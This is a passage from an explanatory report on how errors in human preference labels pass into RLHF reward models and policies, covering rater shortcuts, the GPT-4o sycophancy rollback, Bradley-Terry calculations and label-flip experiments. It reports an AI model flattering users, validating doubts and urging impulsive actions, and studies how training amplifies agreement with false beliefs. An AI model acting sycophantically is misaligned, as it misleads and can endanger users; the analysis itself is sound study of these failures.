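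A qualification helps only with prompts in the right field. One worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the employer had looked for experts in particular areas of biology but, except for one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A biologist may know no more about warfarin than a layperson, and may be less inclined to admit it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, near-experts checking an AI judge deferred to it more often than deep experts did.

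Experts can also face tight time limits. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled at about the same time, so workers had to compete for tasks. This is one person's account of one project, but it suggests that developers can hire experts and then give them too little time to use their expertise.

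### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who is short of time or lacks the knowledge to judge can ask a language model which response is better. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports for the technology news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI in their work. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on these projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One of them said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but this is one person's impression and can't be turned into a rate.

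Another contractor admitted using AI, saying they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. They shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

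OpenAI's projects also employ reviewers to check other contractors' work. Reviewers are instructed not to use AI-detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished very quickly. They must not tell a rater what aroused their suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This also makes it hard for raters who happen to write like an AI to defend themselves.

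Most of these clues are in a rater's prose. But a preference label may be a single click, so a rater who pastes both responses into a chatbot and clicks its choice leaves no prose to inspect, and no suspicious timing if they wait a minute first. The people Cox describes as caught therefore probably pasted AI text into written answers or critiques. The number who let AI make their choices could be larger or smaller.

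A rater who takes a label from a chatbot is approving a judgement they have not checked. The label may be more accurate than the rater's own guess, particularly on a question like the warfarin one. But the developer has paid for human judgement and received a model's, including that model's biases, and several raters who consult the same chatbot will agree with each other for that reason alone.

Cox also interviewed someone who had worked on models for various AI companies, and who either ignored the responses and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. This person doubted that it mattered much, because hundreds of others were rating too. That is reasonable for random choices, which favour no response on average. Deliberately wrong choices are worse because each one cancels another rater's correct choice. Picking the worst response also requires understanding the responses,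 so a comprehension test would not catch this rater.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no timer or reviewer, but their approval contributed to the best-documented failure of this kind. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

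OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model leaned towards responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and attributed the sycophancy to more causes. The model update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said user feedback sometimes favours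 agreeable responses and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it leaves the share of blame due to the thumbs data open. The company did not report training the same update without the new signal, which would have been the obvious test. Nor did it explain what the primary signal consisted of, so outsiders can't tell whether paid raters' labels had been restraining the model. (Experiments that train models on user approval can isolate its effect in a way that this account can't.)

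OpenAI used user approval again when it tested the new model before release. It gave the model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. But a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up clicks was likely to do well on a test that counts them, so the test was a poor check on that part of the training. OpenAI's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

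Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Despite these concerns, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release even when user tests look good.

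It is less clear that the users who clicked had failed to understand anything. Someone can fully understand a flattering answer and enjoy it without being able to judge whether the advice is good for them. OpenAI published nothing about what these users understood, so the episode is good evidence that user approval can favour agreement, but weaker evidence about why.

Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, revealed that OpenAI has contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the contractors check whether each response answers the question and mark it down for faults such as sycophancy, a patronizing tone or claims to personal experience. One reviewer, paid over $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted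 themselves.

These raters flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise assess factual accuracy. The answer "Yes. Ibuprofen is a safe everyday painkiller" could score well because it answers the question, does not flatter the user and contains no mistake obvious to a layperson. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably evaluates accuracy. If so, and if OpenAI keeps the accuracy scores separate from these raters' scores, the raters can do their job properly without knowing about warfarin.

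## How label errors pass into reward models and policies: the mathematics

Case reports do not show how many preference labels are wrong, but one can calculate how a given share of wrong labels would affect a reward model, and then the policy that developers train with it.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score, *r*, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

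P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The logistic function converts the gap, A's score minus B's score, into the chance of choosing A. A gap of zero gives a 50 per cent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90 per cent. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances.

Developers fit the scores by minimizing a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

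loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the rater's choice a 90 per cent chance, and 2.30 if it gave that choice a 10 per cent chance. Each label also produces a gradient on the gap between the two scores, equal in size to the probability the model gave the other response. At a gap of 2.20, a label for the higher-scoring response widens the gap with a gradient of 0.1, and a label against it narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.9. Nine labels for that response therefore balance one against it, and the gap settles where the predicted share of choices matches the real share. If raters choose A with probability *p*, the gap settles at the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

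The loss does not depend on whether a label is correct, though some versions depend on how strongly the rater felt. Lambert describes a variant from Meta's Llama 2 that required a wider gap between the two responses' reward scores for strong preferences than for weak ones, so an ignorant rater who felt sure would have done more damage than one who reported a slight preference. Meta dropped this variant for Llama 3 because it brought smaller improvements after the team scaled up the data.

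### Random errors

Suppose raters who understand the warfarin question pick the correct, hedged answer over the confident wrong one 90 per cent of the time. The reward model then scores the correct answer 2.20 higher. If a fault in the labelling software reverses 20 per cent of the labels at random, the correct answer wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the comparisons, and its lead falls to 1.05.

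The order stays the same, as it would with any rate of random flips below 50 per cent. The main drawback is that a developer would need about six times as many labels to be equally sure which answer raters prefer. A simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. Random noise changed 33.6 per cent of its 300,000 labels, and the trend the researchers had seen with clean labels persisted, though with a slightly looser fit. They suspect that it takes more comparisons for the errors to average out when labels are noisy.

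Random flips also shrink large reward gaps. With 20 per cent of labels reversed, no response can win more than 80 per cent of its comparisons, so no gap can exceed 1.39. A pair that informed raters get right 99 per cent of the time should have a gap of 4.60 but gets 1.35, not much more than the 1.05 for the warfarin pair. The reward model still ranks the better answer first, but it scores a terrible answer only slightly lower than a poor one.

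Other kinds of random error affect obvious cases less. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) represents noise as a "temperature" that divides every score difference. Doubling the temperature lowers the chance of a correct label from 90 per cent to 75 per cent, almost the same as the flips do, but lowers a 99 per cent chance only to 91 per cent. Temperature noise is probably closer to how tired or hurried people behave, since they make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones.

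### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Now suppose that the software works but a share *q* of the raters know nothing about warfarin. They go by tone, and pick the hedged answer only 20 per cent of the time. The correct answer then wins

0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.9 − 0.7*q*

of its comparisons. Once *q* passes 57 per cent, it wins fewer than half and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

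The damage begins well before the order reverses. If 23 per cent of raters go by tone, the correct answer in the warfarin pair wins 74 per cent of the time, the same as with random flips, so nobody could tell from that pair alone which kind of error was present. The two differ on questions where the correct answer is also the confident one. There, the raters who go by tone are right 80 per cent of the time, and the correct answer wins 88 per cent of comparisons, with a gap of 1.97. With random flips, it would still win 74 per cent, with a gap of 1.05.

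Assuming that informed raters don't care about tone, a reward model that fits both kinds of question has to give about 1.5 points for being correct and about 0.46 for sounding confident. If the label errors were random flips, the bonus for confidence would be zero. The reward model then applies the confidence bonus to prompts that nobody rated. On a question where it cannot recognize the correct answer, its scores may depend on tone alone.

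### Asking five raters

Developers can have several raters judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. The table shows the effect as the share of raters who judge by tone increases.

| Raters who go by tone | One rater picks the correct answer | Score gap from single labels | Majority of five picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | +2.20 | 99% |
| 20% | 76% | +1.15 | 91% |
| 40% | 62% | +0.49 | 72% |
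| 60% | 48% | −0.08 | 46% |
| 80% | 34% | −0.66 | 22% |

Majority voting amplifies whichever way the raters already lean. It corrects random flips well: five independent raters who are each right 74 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 89 per cent of the time, which restores the gap to 2.05, close to its value with clean labels. But when 60 per cent of raters judge by tone, a vote of five lowers the chance of a correct label from 48 per cent to about 46, and a vote of 1,001 would lower it to about 10.

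Voting also discards information, because a three-to-two split and a unanimous choice become the same label. Developers can keep the split by using a fraction, such as 0.6, as the label. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes such labels in its coverage of the same training method for diffusion models. A fractional label still favours the wrong answer if the right one received less than half the votes, such as 0.48.

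### When raters make the same mistakes

The last column of the table assumes that the five raters err independently. If their judgements are correlated, *n* raters are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones, where *c* is the correlation between any two of them. Five raters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Even a thousand such raters would count as fewer than two.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this formula to a workforce of 1,000 people in groups of 200 who share an employer, a region and similar tasks. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 people count as about 48 independent raters. They chose 0.1 for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

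Raters' errors can be correlated even if the raters don't copy each other. Suppose that all raters understand 77 per cent of the questions and are each right 90 per cent of the time on those. Nobody understands the other 23 per cent, so everybody goes by tone, which misleads them 80 per cent of the time. The average rater is still right 74 per cent of the time, as before, but the correlation between raters' errors is about 0.45. The majority of five such raters is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent if their errors were independent. Voting makes the answers nearly perfect on the questions they understand but worse on the rest. Adding raters can't help, because the majority is usually wrong on the questions nobody understands.

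This seems more realistic than a labelling project in which every question has the same mix of informed and uninformed raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the prompts' theme affected consistency more than the rater's identity did. A developer would do better to find the 23 per cent of questions and send them to someone else than to hire more raters of the same kind.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that correlation between raters makes the average judgement less precise but does not bias it, and that bias remains even if every rater works alone.

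### More than two answers

With only two responses, the reward model ranks the one with more votes first, but with three or more, it can rank a response below one that got fewer votes when raters compared the two.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, consider an ideal case with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. The scores that minimize the loss then rank responses by their average win rate against all the candidates, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that the same rule applies when raters differ in ways the data do not record, which would include whether they understood the question.

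Suppose half the raters understand the warfarin question, so the correct answer beats the confident wrong answer 55 per cent of the time. The developers also include a third response, which makes the same false claim in clumsy prose. Both informed and uninformed raters prefer the confident wrong answer to the clumsy one 90 per cent of the time. The correct answer beats the clumsy one only 60 per cent of the time, because many uninformed raters prefer any plain "yes" to a hedge.

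If each pair comes up equally often, the correct answer wins 57.5 per cent of its comparisons on average, and the polished wrong answer wins 67.5 per cent. The wrong answer therefore gets the higher score, although most raters preferred the correct one when comparing the two directly. Replacing the clumsy response with a better one could reverse the order again, even with the same raters.

Taking the majority's choice for each pair before training helps here. According to Halpern and colleagues, it makes the reward model rank responses by how many pairwise comparisons they win. The correct answer wins both of its comparisons and comes first, provided that enough people rate each pair to detect a 55 per cent majority. Many developers process their labels this way. InstructGPT could not have gained much from it, since most of its comparisons had only one rater.

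### What training the policy does to a score

When developers train the policy, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal of this weight, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.)

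Because the reward is inside an exponential, small errors in it can have large effects on the policy. Suppose two responses are equally accurate and initially equally likely, but one sounds more confident and gets an undeserved bonus of 0.5, roughly what the raters who judged by tone produced. With β at 0.5, the bonus multiplies the odds of the confident response by 2.7, so the policy picks it 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds by 148, and the policy almost always picks it.

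For the warfarin pair, the effect of training depends on the whole difference in reward between the two answers. If 23 per cent of raters judge by tone, the correct answer's reward is still higher by 1.05 and training makes that answer more common, so the bias shows up mainly as a more confident manner elsewhere. If 60 per cent judge by tone, the wrong answer's reward is higher by 0.08. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, training turns the raters' 52 to 48 split in favour of the wrong answer into 69 to 31. If 80 per cent judge by tone, the policy gives the wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although a third of the labels favoured the correct one.

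Random flips have the opposite effect. With clean labels and β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the correct warfarin answer by 81. After 20 per cent random flips, it multiplies them by only 8, as if the developer had chosen a heavier penalty. A developer who reduced β to compensate would also magnify any directional bias in the same labels.

Some systems skip this training, generate several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward. This also amplifies errors. If one response in ten is confidently wrong and the reward model always scores such responses highest, a system that chooses from 16 responses will return a confidently wrong one 81 per cent of the time.

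### When biased raters make a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formulas in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when this process makes a model agree more often with mistaken users. They took prompts that convey a false belief and divided the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

For the ideal policy, training makes agreement with a false belief more common on a prompt if and only if the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it almost never does, training has little agreement to amplify.

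When the penalty is heavy and the policy moves only a little, the condition simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues connect this to the raters by pairing each agreeing response with each correcting one and averaging the log odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the difference in average reward, so the model becomes more sycophantic if the average is positive and less so if it is negative.

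Light training doesn't always increase sycophancy when raters prefer agreement most of the time, because its effect depends on the average log odds, not the average percentage. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth, which also urges the user to double the dose, wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so light training would reduce sycophancy.

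The result assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can assign any score, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real choices also rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters lean towards agreement by their measure but the reward model favours correction. They also prove that this cannot happen if the lean is strong enough. If all the win rates on these pairs, real and predicted, lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by three percentage points on average, then an average lean of 0.33 on their measure is enough, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 58 per cent of the time.

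With a light penalty, a few responses with very high rewards dominate the outcome. Responses that correct the user might score better on average, while a few especially charming responses that agree with the user score highest. Sycophancy would then fall with light training but rise with heavy training. Developers who check only the average reward would miss the rise.

The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers also generated several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the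 one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

This supports the step from rewards to behaviour but does not test the step from raters to rewards, because the researchers did not examine the labels behind these reward models. The reward models also favoured correction on most prompts, so the theory does not predict that RLHF always makes models more sycophantic.

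The measure of rater bias does not show whether raters share the user's mistake or know that the user is wrong and choose the kinder response anyway. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as on Arena, than when a stranger does. Testing this could at least partly separate the two explanations, but they have not done so.

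They also derive a correction that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The amount is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common than in the starting model. To use the correction, developers would need to detect both the false belief and the agreement reliably, and a detector without information about warfarin would have the same trouble as the raters.

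### Raters whose judgement changes with their state

The warfarin examples treat each rater as either informed or not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that one rater's judgement may also shift with working conditions. In their model, a response has a different score for each state the rater might be in, such as calm or distressed, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies within each state. The reward model learns only the average over the states in which people rated.

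If a fraction *f* of labels come from people in an altered state, and that state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the average probability changes by *f*δ. The warfarin example has the same form, with *f* equal to the share of raters who go by tone and δ equal to −0.7. In one of their own examples, the researchers suppose that 20 per cent of labels come from altered states that each add 15 percentage points to the probability. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the gap in reward is 0.12. With β at 0.1, this small gap more than triples the odds of the favoured response.

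They suspect that prolonged exposure to distressing material makes raters favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The same person might choose differently after a week off, so the shift would reflect neither ignorance nor a lasting difference in values. Testing the reward model on further labels from the same workforce would not reveal the shift, because those labels would contain it too.

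This remains a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data from raters and chose the values of *f* and δ as illustrations, though they propose an audit to look for signs of the effect. The evidence that annotation work causes psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and it does not show that strain changes which chatbot responses people prefer.

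## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers test calculations like these by reversing some of the labels in a real dataset, training a reward model on the result and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the usual procedure as picking a fixed share of the comparisons at random and swapping the chosen and rejected responses. Random swaps imitate raters who guess or click carelessly, but not raters who are swayed by a confident tone.

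### How many swaps halve the signal

Wu, who ran the swapping experiment on human raters, also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of its 160,800 training labels. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) five times at each level and Gemma (2 billion parameters) three times, from different random starting points, and tested them all on 8,552 comparisons that kept their original labels.

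Wu measured the average margin, the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the other. The margin halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma, according to a curve fitted to the results. Pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, changed much less. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points at 10 per cent corruption, 2.5 at 20 per cent and 4.5 at 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information, it lost 17.4 points and did no better than guessing.

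By the Bradley-Terry formula, randomly reversing 25 per cent of labels should at least halve every score gap if the reward model fits its labels perfectly. DeBERTa's result agrees with that, but halving Gemma's margin took a higher percentage of reversed labels. Wu trained each model for only one pass through the data, so a perfect fit was unlikely. The Gemma figure is also less certain, because Wu trained no models with between 30 and 50 per cent of labels reversed and took the halving point from the fitted curve.

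Wu infers from the 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers that 10 to 15 per cent of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong before any were deliberately corrupted. This estimate looks low, because if two equally accurate raters err independently and agree 63 per cent of the time, each is wrong about 25 per cent of the time. On that assumption, about a third of the labels DeBERTa was trained on were wrong when its margin halved, including both the original errors and the deliberate ones.

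### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, not on the size of its lead. In the warfarin example, flipping 20 per cent of labels lowered the correct answer's lead from 2.20 to 1.05, and flipping 40 per cent would lower it to 0.32. The pair counts as correct in all three cases. Accuracy falls only when the lead becomes so small that chance variation in training can reverse it, so accuracy can stay high as more labels are flipped and then drop sharply.

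The drops in accuracy also look small because the starting scores were not far above chance. DeBERTa started at about 67 per cent, 17 points above chance, so a loss of 4.5 points removed about a quarter of that margin.

Many individual rankings can change while overall accuracy stays nearly the same. With 10 per cent of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3 per cent of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1 per cent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2 per cent from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway, because models trained on the same labels from different starting points also disagree about close pairs.

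More sensitive statistical tests did detect the corruption, even at 10 per cent. But they required several trained models or a reference model trained on labels known to be clean, and developers seldom have either. Wu cites a real scoring fault in UltraFeedback's AI-generated ratings that went unnoticed for months until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

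Wu also claims that corrupted models rely more on the length of a response, with the correlation between length and score growing from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.39 at 50 per cent corruption. But the 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely length and score follow a straight line, and the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30 per cent corruption and then fell to 0.15 at 50 per cent. The Spearman correlation was highest at 50 per cent, so the order of the scores probably did come to depend more on length, but not necessarily by as much as Wu claims.

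The rise up to 30 per cent still needs explaining, because random errors should not favour long answers. A reward model that learns less from its labels may rely more on simple features such as length. Random label noise could then bias the scores in one direction.

### Close calls and clear ones

In another test, Wu chose which 30 per cent of labels to swap. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa ranked 40 per cent of test pairs differently from the original model after the small-margin swaps, compared with 23 per cent after the large-margin swaps and about 20 per cent after random swaps.

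If this is right, a developer should worry most about comparisons that raters find difficult. Wu suggests that choice blindness is most likely on these comparisons, though the paper's evidence for that comes from AI judges with weak preferences, not from the human participants.

The result is hard to reconcile with the training formula. A reversed label on a clear pair changes the scores more than one on a close pair, so it should do more damage. Wu argues that a reward model learns most of what it knows from close pairs, but does not test this separately.

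The meaning of Wu's finding about close calls also depends on how the pairs were ranked, which the paper does not explain. If the margins came from a reward model and could be negative, the "lowest-margin" pairs would include those where the model scored the response the human rejected above the one the human chose. *RLTHF* (2025), which proposes a way of directing human labelling to difficult comparisons, reversed the labels on such pairs, amounting to 25 per cent of HH-RLHF. Models trained on the altered labels did better than models trained on the originals. This suggests that many of the disputed labels were wrong, although reversing them may also have helped by making the data more consistent and so easier to learn. Wu's finding needs caution until someone repeats the targeted swaps with a stated measure of difficulty.

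### Choosing the best of 64 responses

Wu also checked whether reward models trained on corrupted labels lead to worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring response from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to all 64. Wu graded the picks with the "gold" reward model, which was trained on the original labels.

The gold score improved by 0.335 over a response taken at random when the uncorrupted model chose from 64 responses. The improvement shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50 per cent corruption. The scores that the corrupted models gave their chosen responses still rose as they had more responses to choose from.

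Those scores would rise with any reward model, because the highest of 64 numbers is almost always higher than the highest of two, even when the numbers are random. The useful finding is that the gold score stopped rising. A developer who watched only the reward model's scores would miss this and believe that the answers were getting better.

The gold model is also a weak standard. It matched held-out human choices only about two-thirds of the time, and it was trained on the same HH-RLHF labels, with any errors or biases they contained. If the original raters preferred confident wrong answers, the gold model would probably reward them too. The test therefore measures how far the corrupted models depart from the original labels rather than from the truth. The uncorrupted model's gain of 0.335 also looks too high, because that model appears to have scored its own selections.

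Wu did not train a policy against the corrupted scores. Full RLHF changes the policy repeatedly and might lead it to produce responses that a corrupted reward model badly overrates. Picking from 64 ordinary responses would rarely turn up any of these.

### Why label-flip experiments disagree

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion than Wu. They trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and found that performance held up until 30 to 40 per cent of labels were flipped at random. The table shows the share of its best accuracy each model kept when 30 per cent of labels were flipped.

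| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the losses, because random guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. If the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 peaked at 70 per cent accuracy on HH-RLHF, keeping 78.9 per cent of that would leave it at about 55 per cent, close to chance.

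The two studies describe their results differently but found much the same thing. As Shen and colleagues added errors to the labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50 per cent, which means the margins shrank. Shen and colleagues emphasize accuracy and so call the datasets "extremely noise invariant", while Wu emphasizes the margin.

A smaller margin can bring a model's confidence closer to its actual success rate. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the two fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30 per cent of them flipped. The model trained on the original labels was overconfident, and the noise happened to offset this.

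Other measures can also contradict accuracy. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports that one model's test accuracy rose slightly with added label noise, but its scores followed the true ones less closely and its responses won fewer comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about the size of errors. On a public benchmark, a standard reward model got 433 comparisons wrong, by an average of 3.83 points and sometimes by as much as 20. A model trained to predict how strongly raters preferred a response got 282 wrong, by an average of 0.50. Part of that difference in points may reflect the scale each model uses for its scores.

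The same paper shows how much the type of noise matters. When the researchers moved every label by one step on a seven-step scale, an 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with the original labels. A one-step change seldom reverses a preference, so this "100 per cent corruption" is mild. The model also did as well as with clean labels when they replaced 25 per cent of the labels with random ones. But a random label on that scale points the wrong way only about three times in seven, so replacing 25 per cent reverses about 11 per cent, which makes it a much weaker test than flipping 25 per cent.

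Errors concentrated in certain kinds of comparison do more harm than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) flipped labels according to features of the two responses, such as their length, so that some kinds of pair were nearly always labelled wrongly and others nearly always correctly. Flipping 30 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels this way reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68.2 to 55.4 per cent, or 81 per cent of its original level. Shen's model of the same size kept 95 per cent of its original accuracy on the same dataset with random flips. Xu's team used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a separate reward model, so the type of noise may not explain the whole difference. The result is consistent with the earlier calculation that errors are hardest to average out when they fall on the same questions.

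The effect of model size is unclear. Wu's larger model withstood more corruption, but it also had a different architecture. In Shen's experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF than much smaller models did. The chat version did better on both, perhaps because it had already gone through RLHF, partly on HH-RLHF.

Even win rates, which measure how often an AI judge prefers the trained model's answers to the starting model's, give inconsistent results. On a version of the Anthropic data, Xu and colleagues found that flipping 10 per cent of labels lowered DPO's accuracy only from 98.9 to 93.5 per cent but its win rate from 87 to 34 per cent. On UltraFeedback with 40 per cent flipped, accuracy was close to guessing while the win rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

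By contrast, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that in training on automatically checked answers, wrong reference answers lowered mathematical accuracy at every error rate tested, with measurable losses at 20 to 30 per cent and no "safe" threshold. The study measured whether the final model solved problems correctly, which is a more demanding test than whether a reward model still ranks two responses in the right order. It did not involve preference labels, so its figures do not carry over to them directly.

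### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows what share of labels are wrong, training can allow for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a method called robust DPO, or rDPO, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as recorded − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 20 per cent of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2) and answer A is really preferred. The recorded label favours A 80 per cent of the time, which contributes 0.8 × (0.8 × loss for A − 0.2 × loss for B) to the average loss. It favours B the other 20 per cent of the time, which contributes 0.2 × (0.8 × loss for B − 0.2 × loss for A). The terms for B cancel, leaving 0.6 × loss for A. Dividing by 1 − 2ε, which is also 0.6, gives the loss a clean label would have produced.

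The formula is exact only on average. As ε approaches 50 per cent, it divides by a number close to zero and magnifies small chance variations in the data. At 45 per cent, it counts the recorded label 5.5 times and subtracts the reversed one 4.5 times. At 50 per cent, it fails, as it should, because the labels contain no information to recover.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the predicted probability instead. If *p* is the true chance that a rater prefers the recorded winner and ε is the flip rate, the chance of seeing that label after random flips is (1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*). The reward model learns the value of *p* that best fits the flipped labels. For the warfarin pair with 20 per cent of labels flipped, solving 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.74 restores the original probability of 90 per cent and the original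 gap of 2.20.

The method also gives almost no influence to labels that strongly contradict the model's scores, so most of the training effect comes from pairs of answers that the model scores similarly. This protects the model from stray labelling mistakes. But if the model has already learned to score confident answers higher, labels from informed raters who disagree will also tend to have little influence.

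In practice, nobody knows the noise rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that 5 to 20 per cent covers most real datasets, while Wang and colleagues cite 20 to 40 per cent. Wang and colleagues treat the rate as a setting to tune and prove that guessing too high is harmless, but their proof assumes that one response is always truly preferred, with no real disagreement between raters.

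When raters do disagree, guessing too high an error rate exaggerates the majority view. If the developer guesses 25 per cent for the warfarin pair instead of the true 20, the gap becomes 3.89 instead of 2.20. With a guess of 30 per cent, no finite gap is large enough. That guess would also turn a 60 to 40 split over tone, with no mistakes in it, into 75 to 25, because the correction would treat some of the minority's values as errors.

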